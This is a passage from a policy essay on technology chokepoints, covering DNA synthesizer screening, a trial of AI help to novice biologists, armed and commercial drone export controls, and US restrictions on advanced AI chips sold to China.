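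Governments could control a DNA synthesis machine when the manufacturer sells it, when someone uses it, or when the owner buys supplies for it. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed licences for both the machines and their reagents, the chemicals they consume. A machine may last for years and change hands, but its owner has to keep buying reagents, so a rule on reagents could cover machines already in use. The rule would work only while few companies made the reagents and other industries had little use for them.

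American policy has concentrated on the machines. In 2023 HHS recommended that manufacturers sell them only to legitimate users, keep track of them, build in screening and record what the machines make. Several commenters on a draft pointed out that a manufacturer would have to track each machine for its whole life, and that HHS had not explained how. The 2024 framework also called for built-in screening, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explained to manufacturers. Under the 2026 policy, a new machine must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline work.

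This restores the chokepoint, in principle, because the machine's owner again needs an outside party's approval for each piece of DNA. Manufacturers can similarly build a control into modern AI chips before selling them. But the DNA policy applies only to new machines, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about the many already in laboratories. 王 reported that the policy encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to buy these back or accept them in trade for new ones. The longer a government waits to require such a control, the more machines without it will be in use.

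### Skill, and a trial of help from AI

Turning synthetic DNA into a virus takes laboratory skill. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down, such as how to keep cells alive and free of contamination. Some scholars argued in the 2010s that this was a bigger barrier than access to DNA, and that cheaper synthesis had changed the danger less than many people feared. If they were right, skill would remain a scarce input after DNA becomes a commodity.

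AI models might make laboratory skill less scarce by tutoring novices, and this worry has become one reason for controlling the models themselves. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomized trial from June to August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants worked alone on tasks that represent the stages of making a virus from a known sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

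Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The models often gave wrong answers when participants asked which materials they needed for the DNA work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

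The trial found some signs that AI helped. In cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80 and 63 percent, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

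So few people finished the core tasks that the main result is only weak evidence that AI makes no difference. It is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 percent. The models are also well over a year old, and newer ones may make fewer of the mistakes that held people back in the DNA work. The trial tested only novices working alone for eight weeks. A person with some training, more time or a colleague to ask might get more out of the same models.

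The failures in both groups are stronger evidence that skill matters. About 94 percent of participants did not complete the core tasks, even though the researchers supplied the building, equipment and materials. But nine people with little experience completed them in one summer, without a teacher. A lack of skill stops most beginners, at least for a while, but few professionals. DiEuliis and others judged in 2017 that many molecular biologists could carry out the horsepox work, and Epstein and colleagues expect the number of people with relevant skills to grow with the biotechnology industry.

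No government can license this skill as it licenses a machine, because universities teach it to everyone who wants to work in medicine or biology. Screening is therefore most useful against people who have the training but not the organism. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, hopes the 2026 policy will lead companies to screen all their customers, which would make it harder for a lone expert to get dangerous DNA. Gronvall agrees that screening is necessary but notes that there are other ways to obtain a pathogen besides synthesis, and would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural outbreaks.

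## Armed and commercial drones

The main international limit on armed drones is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement that now has 35 members. The United States and six other countries founded it in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles and other unmanned vehicles that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members apply common export rules through their own laws and tell each other about sales they refuse.

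The strictest rules cover Category I, which includes any drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. Members should have "a strong presumption to deny" these exports and approve them only on "rare occasions," according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). They may never export factories for making such drones. Drones that fly as far but carry less fall into Category II, where governments have more freedom to approve exports.

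The regime exempts manned aircraft but covers drones, whether armed or not. In 1987 most drones were targets for testing missiles or surveillance craft with a very short range, so they seemed more like missiles than manned aircraft. Later drones could fly for hours or days and return to base, but the old categories still applied.

The limit was also too high to cover many useful armed drones. Ford (2020), in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, a State Department paper, explains that the regime used a 500-kilogram payload and a 300-kilometer range to define a nuclear-capable missile. A drone can attack trucks or tanks with a much smaller payload. Unlike the Stanford study's upper bound for supercomputers, this limit was based on one of the most demanding uses, so a manufacturer could build a good armed drone that stayed below it.

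### Buyers the United States refused

Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann counted 18 more countries that obtained them by 2019 in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020). Eleven of the 18 bought from China, according to the full article, reprinted in the magazine Majalla. The United States exported armed drones only to France in that period.

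American officials refused other buyers mainly because of the Missile Technology Control Regime. A 2015 policy also required customers to obey international law and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which usually bought American weapons, had reportedly turned to Chinese drones by February 2016, according to Fortune's *These Countries Have Armed Drones* (2016).

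China is not a member of the regime, although it promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines. It says that its export models fall just below Category I, but the Congressional Research Service cites press and expert reports that China exports Category I drones. China also asks less about how buyers will use the drones. Nine of its 11 customers were not democracies in the year they first got armed drones.

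*Proliferated Drones*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that American restrictions had not significantly slowed the spread of drones because countries could buy from China or Israel instead. Turkey then entered the market with the Bayraktar TB2, which it first sold abroad in 2018, to Qatar. By 2021 Turkey had overtaken China as the largest supplier of military drones. In 2022 six countries acquired military drones for the first time, and all six bought armed TB2s.

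CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) counts 69 sales of armed drones by Turkey, China and the United States to 40 countries from 2018 to September 2023. Turkey made 65 percent of the sales, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates moved from Chinese drones to Turkish ones as their relations with Turkey improved. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish drones enter fleets across Arab states* reported that Saudi Arabia's 2023 contract includes technology transfer and joint production. Saudi Arabia may therefore become a supplier itself.

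American restraint clearly helped these sellers find customers. In The Wire China's *The Drone Dealer* (2021), an analyst named Bronk said that drones were fairly simple to make compared with fighter jets, and that the main barrier in the market was the American refusal to export them. China and Turkey might have built armed drones anyway, since both wanted them for their own forces. The refusals also reduced American influence, because the United States can stop supplying spare parts and ammunition to its own customers if they break its rules. At one point even France needed American permission to arm the American drones it had bought.

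The spread of armed drones doesn't show that the regime failed at its original purpose of limiting the means to deliver nuclear weapons. The 40 countries bought drones to carry conventional weapons, and the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear whether any country is acquiring drones to develop or produce cruise missiles. The regime's members were using a rule about nuclear delivery to control a much more common kind of weapon.

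### The American exceptions of 2020 and 2025

From 2017 the United States asked the other members to loosen the rule for slower drones. On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration acted alone, announcing that it would treat as Category II certain Category I drones that could not fly faster than 800 kilometers per hour. This removed the presumption of denial for the Reaper, the best-known American armed drone. American manufacturers had lobbied for such a change for years, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. The Biden administration kept the policy.

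In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports case by case, much as it does exports of manned fighter aircraft. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* quotes an unnamed official who told Reuters that this would make the United States "the premier drone provider." The aim had shifted from keeping large drones scarce to winning back customers from Turkey and China.

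The 2020 change had done little to achieve that. CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones over the next three years. Buyers already had other suppliers, and Turkey delivered quickly.

Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official and critic of the exceptions, warned in 2018 that looser rules for drones could later justify looser rules for conventionally armed missiles. By contrast, *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls the 2025 change modest and argues that the United States should spread its own missiles and drones more widely among selected countries.

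### Quadcopters as weapons

The missile regime never applied to consumer quadcopters, the small four-rotor drones people buy to take photographs, because they carry too little and fly too short a distance. In October 2016 the Islamic State killed two Kurdish soldiers with a cheap-looking drone carrying explosives. The group did not need a foreign government to sell it weapons, because anyone could already buy a camera drone.

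Ukraine has since turned small drones into a mass-produced weapon. In late 2023 President Volodymyr Zelensky promised that the country would make a million drones the next year, and many people doubted it. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that by July 2026 he put annual output at 10 million and the target at 20 million. These totals include other kinds of drone, and they come from a government seeking foreign money to expand production. Even at half that output, no licensing office could examine each sale.

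### Long-range drones made from ordinary parts

Iran developed a different weapon, the Shahed, which flies hundreds of kilometers and explodes when it hits its target. It has the range of a Category I system, but its payload is only a small fraction of the 500-kilogram threshold. Iran is outside the regime in any case. CNAS lists Russia, Tajikistan, Hezbollah, the Houthis in Yemen and Palestinian Islamic Jihad among the customers for Iranian attack drones. Russia now assembles Shaheds itself at Alabuga, in Tatarstan.

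Ukrainian investigators took apart a Shahed that they had recovered in 2022. CNN reported in January 2023 that 40 of the 52 components they removed appeared to come from 13 American companies. The others came from companies in Canada, Switzerland, Japan, Taiwan and China. The American companies did not necessarily sell to Iran, because common chips, like workstations in the 1990s, pass through many dealers, and their manufacturers usually don't know who finally uses them.

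Sanctions have changed where Russia buys critical technology. Bloomberg reported that China was supplying nearly 90 percent of the critical technology Russia obtained despite Western restrictions, up from 80 percent a year earlier.

The prices of these weapons differ enormously. Kuwait's 2023 contract for 18 TB2s was worth $370 million, or about $20.6 million per aircraft. The other prices below are commonly cited estimates, and those for the Shahed vary widely.

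| Class of drone | Approximate cost of one | Number for the price of one TB2 |
|---|---|---|
| Large armed drone (Bayraktar TB2) | $20.6 million | 1 |
| Long-range attack drone (Shahed) | $20,000–50,000 | 400–1,000 |
| Small armed quadcopter | About $500 | About 41,000 |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because Kuwait's price probably includes ground equipment and training, and a TB2 can fly many missions while a Shahed flies one. But a militia that could never afford a TB2 can still buy hundreds of quadcopters.

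### How fast drones were expected to spread

In 2016 scholars disagreed about how quickly other countries would catch up with the United States in drone warfare. *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2016) argued that it would take a long time, because designing an advanced drone requires laboratories, test facilities and experience that a country cannot easily borrow from other industries. Using one also requires trained people and supporting systems. The paper examined armed drones, surveillance drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving onto a target, and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them.

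France spent almost 15 years trying to imitate American and Israeli surveillance drones, then decided to buy Reapers in 2013. The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016) reported that Turkey had not managed to build its own version of the Predator, the Reaper's predecessor, and was trying to buy Reapers too. Most countries also had no communications satellites, so they could not fly a drone much beyond 100 kilometers.

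In *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* (2016), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, Kreps and Fuhrmann expected drones to spread more widely than Gilli and Gilli did. They pointed out that almost a dozen countries already had armed drones. They thought drones would be most useful to governments fighting militants or repressing their own people, and to the militants themselves. They did not expect drones to matter much in wars between countries, because air defenses could easily shoot them down. Gilli and Gilli agreed with this and cited the paper as support. The two groups disagreed about how many countries would get useful drones, but much less about how those drones would affect the balance of power.

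Horowitz and colleagues were right that large armed drones would spread. Turkey, which Gilli and Gilli had used as an example of failure, became the world's leading supplier within five years. Gilli and Gilli may still have been right that such drones are hard to design, but most countries could buy finished ones from Turkey or China instead. Ordering synthetic DNA online similarly lets a government skip a difficult step.

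The point Horowitz and colleagues made about supporting systems has held up better. Sarah Kreps, one of Horowitz's co-authors, told Fortune in 2016 that the United States and a few allies formed an upper tier, with the satellites, data links and foreign bases to operate drones around the world, while buyers of Chinese drones were in a lower tier. Few countries have joined the upper tier since, but a government fighting a rebellion at home does not need to be in it. *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) argues that drones have made civil wars longer and deadlier, which is close to what Horowitz and colleagues expected.

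Both groups underestimated drones in wars between countries. In 2020 Azerbaijan used Turkish drones against Armenia's tanks, artillery and Soviet-era air defenses, apparently with great success. Better air defenses can still stop drones. In July 2026 the Houthis said they had shot down a Saudi Akıncı, a larger Turkish model.

Gilli and Gilli were most clearly wrong about small drones. They wrote that terrorists and militias had much more cost-effective alternatives, such as mortars and car bombs. Horowitz and colleagues correctly saw the appeal of a cheap drone that could hit a precise target without a suicide bomber. Nobody on either side of the debate predicted that two large armies would depend on such drones. An article in Foreign Affairs attributes the drones' success in Ukraine partly to neither army controlling the air and both losing many of their armored forces early in the war.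 Drones may be less useful to armies fighting under other conditions.

Gilli and Gilli had studied loitering munitions and concluded that they were hard to make, but the Shahed avoids much of the difficulty by flying to a fixed location instead of searching for a target. Iran and Russia needed a weapon that was good enough to hit a power station, cheap enough to lose and easy to make in large numbers, even if it did not match the best Western weapons. Research can correctly estimate how long a rival will take to copy an advanced weapon and still overlook a simpler one that meets the rival's needs.

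### Control moves to the parts

China now has more control over drones than the United States ever did, because it makes so many of the parts. Small drones use electric motors that need strong magnets, and China produces about 90 percent of the world's rare-earth magnets. It also makes most of the world's lithium-ion batteries. As finished drones became common, the chokepoint moved from the drones to these inputs, and so from the United States to China.

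In October 2024, China imposed sanctions on Skydio, a leading American drone maker, over its sales to Taiwan. Skydio lost its battery supplier and began limiting customers to one battery per drone, the Financial Times reported. In April 2025, China started requiring licences to export several rare-earth metals and magnets that contain them. Those rules applied to every industry that uses the magnets, including carmaking.

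The United States has been trying to reduce its dependence by restricting imports. Most electronic devices need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell them. The FCC refuses approval to products on its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. In December 2025 it added foreign-made drones and their critical components to the list. The list used to name particular companies, but *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes a shift toward whole categories of foreign technology.

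These rules block new models, but sellers may still import models that the FCC approved earlier, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). The FCC has proposed to close that gap. In July 2026 it proposed ending imports and sales of approved drones from nine companies, though owners could keep flying the ones they had, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). In August it proposed withdrawing approval from three models made by DJI, the largest Chinese drone company, by classing the laser sensors that help them avoid obstacles as military-grade, Space War's *The FCC's August 2026 notice would retroactively pull sales clearance* (2026) reported. Japan's officials had reasoned similarly about the PlayStation 2.

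American import limits cannot make drones scarce in other countries. They could create a market for American motors and batteries, which would weaken China's control over the supply of those parts, but American buyers have to pay more or wait while domestic factories grow.

China tightened its rules at about the same time. On 5 August 2026 it announced a strict case-by-case review of all controlled drone items bound for the United States, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026). In October it revised its controls for every destination, effective 18 November. Under the new thresholds, reported in Chen's *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (2026), exporters need a licence for drones that can fly out of the operator's sight and stay up for three hours or more. Drones that last between 30 minutes and three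 hours and can handle strong wind qualify for a simpler procedure, in which the exporter files information before each shipment. American officials had made the same kind of concession for computers. A Chinese magazine editor explained that some once-sensitive drones had become common in farming and power-line inspection.

The November rules also cover certain engines, electric motors, speed controllers and radio modules. Some of the engines are the type Russia uses in its Shaheds, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). Ukraine had given China details of the components and their manufacturers, and its sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, thanked Beijing for the new controls.

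China could probably do more to slow the production of Shaheds than Western governments can, since its factories supply parts that Russia would struggle to replace quickly. But a licence requirement only reduces supply if officials refuse licences, and China has given little sign that it wants to cut Russia off. Its commerce ministry said it would approve applications that met the requirements, and Vlasiuk said the controls still did not cover some critical components of Russian drones. Refusing too many licences could also push customers to make their own parts, as India made its own supercomputer.

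## Advanced AI chips

Advanced AI chips are much harder to replace than drone parts. Developers use them to train and run AI models, and only a few companies can make the main components. Those companies are in the United States or in places that cooperate with it on export controls, mainly Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Since October 2022 the United States has used this position to restrict China's supply. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, US aims included holding back Chinese work on AI and supercomputers.

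Analysts usually count these chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The unit doesn't account for differences in memory and software, so it usually makes Chinese chips look better than they are.

### Who can make them

In a finished AI chip, one or more pieces of silicon called logic dies do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside them and supply data fast enough to keep them busy. Nvidia of the United States designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the logic dies. The Korea Times (2026) reported that Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States have long dominated HBM.

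To make a logic die, TSMC uses light to print a pattern of tiny transistors on a silicon wafer, a step called lithography. Finer patterns fit more transistors into the same area. The finest require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Commercial development of EUV began in 1997, but TSMC did not use it to produce 5-nanometer chips until 2020. (The number of nanometers labels a generation of chips, with smaller numbers for newer generations.) Nikon and Canon, two established Japanese makers of lithography machines, failed to turn EUV into a product.

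China has no commercial EUV machines, because the United States persuaded the Netherlands to block a sale in 2019. Chinese factories use an older technology, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, and ASML has 98.7 percent of that market too. The factories can make 7-nanometer chips by printing each layer in several passes, but this is slow and expensive.

| Component or step | Leading suppliers | Main Chinese challenger | Estimated Chinese lag |
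|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | Huawei | 3–4 years |
| Logic manufacturing | TSMC | SMIC | 3–5 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT | 3–4 years |
| EUV lithography | ASML | A state-backed prototype | Commercial use in the late 2030s |

The design estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI, the lithography estimate from the AI Futures Project, and the other two from CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026). The SMIC figure may be too low, because TSMC began 7-nanometer production in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometer chips, while 7 nanometers is still the most advanced generation China makes in quantity.

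CXMT, founded in 2016, shows how long it can take a newcomer to catch up, even with outside help. It started with patents from Qimonda, a failed German memory company, and recruited engineers from South Korea and Taiwan. SemiAnalysis reports that Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to it. Ten years after its founding, CXMT was planning to mass-produce HBM3 memory, while SK Hynix had already moved on to HBM4.

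### From the October 2022 rule to the November 2026 rule

The October 2022 rule restricted AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set one limit for a chip's arithmetic speed and another for the speed of its connections to other chips. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both. Nvidia therefore designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections but nearly full arithmetic speed. Chinese customers bought almost 240,000 of them in about a year, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*.

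BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by tightening the limit on arithmetic speed. To address purchases through third countries, the new rule also required a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with headquarters or a parent company in a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer was located. Chip factories had to look for signs that a customer's design was a restricted AI chip, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

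Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of its best chip at the time but very fast memory. This made it poor for training models but good for running them. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. Like Mtops, the limit measured only part of what made a machine useful, so Nvidia could stay under it while improving the features it didn't measure.

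In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself, which China had been buying for its own AI chips. By then Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks.

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious attempt to control chips in third countries. It required licences worldwide, with conditions that varied by country group, and also restricted some AI models. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) infers that one aim was to concentrate computing for the largest models in the United States and trusted partner countries. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* notes that most of the rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce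 the rule.

This left companies unsure what the law was. The Diffusion Rule had absorbed the 2023 restriction on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so they did not know whether that restriction still applied. A year later, BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance that it did.

Policy on sales to China changed even more often. The Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, after which China restricted imports. In January 2026 the United States agreed to consider licences for the H200, a chip with about seven times the H20's arithmetic speed. BIS would previously have refused these sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) required an American laboratory to test samples from each shipment and limited a manufacturer's shipments of a chip to China to half the number it had shipped to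 American customers.

In November 2026 BIS moved to restrict remote access to advanced chips. A Chinese company could not import Nvidia's best chips, but it could rent them in a Malaysian data center and use them over the internet. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 H100s or 220 of Nvidia's newer B300s. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes.

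Unlike the old supercomputer limits, the rule counts linked machines together, even across data centers, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting up a cluster. To make smuggling harder, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there. It formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, but it revives part of that rule's approach by requiring licences for particular countries because chips might be diverted from them.

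One remaining gap is that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

### Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, estimated in 2026 how much computing power China had obtained by each route.

| Source of computing | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
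|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented overseas | 1.0 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about an eighth of the world's supply. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, was nearly the same. ChinaTalk supports laws that would make cloud companies identify their Chinese customers, and a large estimate for rented computing strengthens the case for those laws.

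Estimates of smuggling are uncertain because nobody knows how much goes undetected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. One starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists said had gone missing and assumes that such cases were probably about a quarter of the real total. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by their likely sales. The alleged cases total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two of them, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of that, so the estimate depends heavily on unproven allegations.

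The think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of about 20,000 to 800,000. Estimates by ChinaTalk and Epoch AI broadly agree with this one, but they are not independent of it, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method.

Nanos and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each chip and its supporting equipment draw 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. This is higher than Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips through 2025, but the two may be compatible because the SemiAnalysis figure includes most of 2026.

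SemiAnalysis cites public trade data in which the value of servers China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records as exports to China. China counts goods by where they were made, while Taiwan counts them by where they are shipped first, so goods that pass through Malaysia can produce a gap. Legal shipments of ordinary servers could produce the same gap. The high price per unit is better evidence that many of the servers contained AI chips. SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data behind its estimate, so it has a reason to present that data as decisive.

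Renting was probably the largest route, and ChinaTalk considered it the hardest to measure. The biggest uncertainty was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, linked to the American company Oracle and to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese developers could use distant chips for large training runs, citing communication delays. This reasoning seems wrong, since during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data center. Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad are a more likely obstacle.

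Licensed sales could become a larger source of computing power for China than either smuggling or renting. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favors controls, compared how much computing power the United States and China would acquire in 2026 under different policies. IFP calculated that the United States would acquire 31 times as much as China if it banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. Approving the B30A, a chip that Nvidia proposed to sell in China, would reduce that ratio to less than 4. If other American companies sold comparable chips there too, China could acquire slightly more than the United States. Because the figure of 31 assumes no smuggling, it makes licensing appear to reduce the American lead by more than it would in practice.

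These calculations also assume that China wants to buy the chips. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (August 2026) still described H200 shipments as highly uncertain, although China was reportedly considering easing its own import restrictions.

### How good Chinese chips are

Huawei's best current chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Because Huawei's chips are slower, its output would equal 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

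Much of that output depends on foreign parts. Epoch AI estimates that about 430,000 of the chips use stockpiled or smuggled HBM from an older generation, and another 80,000 use newer smuggled HBM. Half of the total, 750,000 chips, use a slower kind of memory, and only about 240,000 have Chinese-made HBM. The foreign stockpile should run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

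SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's logic dies, is limited by its lithography machines. Its best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) judged that this process would produce too many faulty dies to be practical for large AI chips. Huawei has partly avoided the problem by using smaller dies, which are less likely to contain defects.

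SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about manufacturing. It calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. That is compatible with Epoch AI's low forecast, because a logic die is of limited use without fast memory. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* expects China to become self-sufficient in memory by 2027 or 2028. A large gap with Nvidia could still remain, since a country can make all its own memory without making much of it.

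Huawei tries to compensate for slow chips by connecting more of them. It already sells a system that links 384 chips and plans one with 8,192, while Nvidia's current racks link 72. But some connections in the planned system would pass through shared parts of the network that may be congested, so it would work well only on some tasks. Software is another weakness. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it could not complete the run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

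TrendForce expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90 percent of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. The share is high partly because so few foreign chips are entering legally, and Chinese companies still seek out Nvidia chips when they can get them.

Lithography will probably take China the longest. The AI Futures Project based its forecast on ASML's history. One method added the time the industry had needed to the date when China began similar work. Another matched China's latest prototypes to old ASML machines and counted forward from there. The project forecast large-scale use of Chinese DUV machines for 7-nanometer chips between 2032 and 2038, and of Chinese EUV machines between 2037 and 2044.

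A forecast based on one company's experience could easily be wrong. China knows which of ASML's experiments failed, has hired former ASML employees and has far more state funding. AI could also speed up the engineering, which seems the most likely reason for the forecast date to be too late. On the other hand, ASML developed its machines with the world's best chipmakers and component suppliers, and China's are weaker.

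Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. His EUV prediction conflicts less with the longer forecasts than it seems, because ASML had pre-commercial EUV machines for 13 years before commercial production began.

### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group, which sells research on China, modeled two American policies in *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026. In one, the United States makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the other, it strictly limits remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws licences for the H200. The table shows computing power installed in the United States as a multiple of all the computing power available to Chinese companies.

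| US policy | Chinese chip production | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Grows slowly | 7 | 5 |
| Transactional | Grows quickly | 7 | 3 |
| Strict | Grows slowly | 12 | 17 |
| Strict | Grows quickly | 12 | 5 |

Strict enforcement makes a difference as early as 2027, when the ratio would be 12 with it and about 6 or 7 without it. By 2030, Chinese production matters at least as much as American policy. If production grows slowly, strict enforcement makes the American advantage 3.4 times as large as it would be under the transactional policy, but only 1.7 times as large if production grows quickly.

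However, if strict enforcement is itself what makes Chinese production grow quickly, the ratio in 2030 would be 5 under either strict enforcement or the transactional policy. Strict enforcement would have given the United States only a few years of greater advantage. The case for strict enforcement beyond the late 2020s therefore depends heavily on how much controls speed up Chinese production.

Rhodium expects that the United States probably won't commit fully to either policy, because of fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House. China has ways to retaliate. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors but China dominant in critical raw materials.

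Both sides of the debate have strong commercial interests. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance and that the United States should keep China dependent on American chips, which Nvidia would sell. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers, wants controls tightened while the United States has a large lead. It also argues that American companies can't risk slowing down for safety unless China slows too.

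### Do controls speed up substitution?

Chinese chipmakers used to avoid Chinese equipment because foreign machines worked better. After export controls began, they bought many more Chinese machines for etching, cleaning and depositing material on wafers. These sales gave the equipment makers money and, perhaps more important, experience from having their machines used in production.

Investors have moved in the same direction. TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* cites Morgan Stanley data, first reported by the South China Morning Post, on 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026. About one in five companies that listed in 2026 worked on products China depended on foreign suppliers for, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. Most of the 2026 group were in the semiconductor supply chain. The timing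 fits the argument, but the figures only count companies that raised money and don't measure whether their machines work. The Chinese government also influences which companies can list, so the trend partly reflects its priorities.

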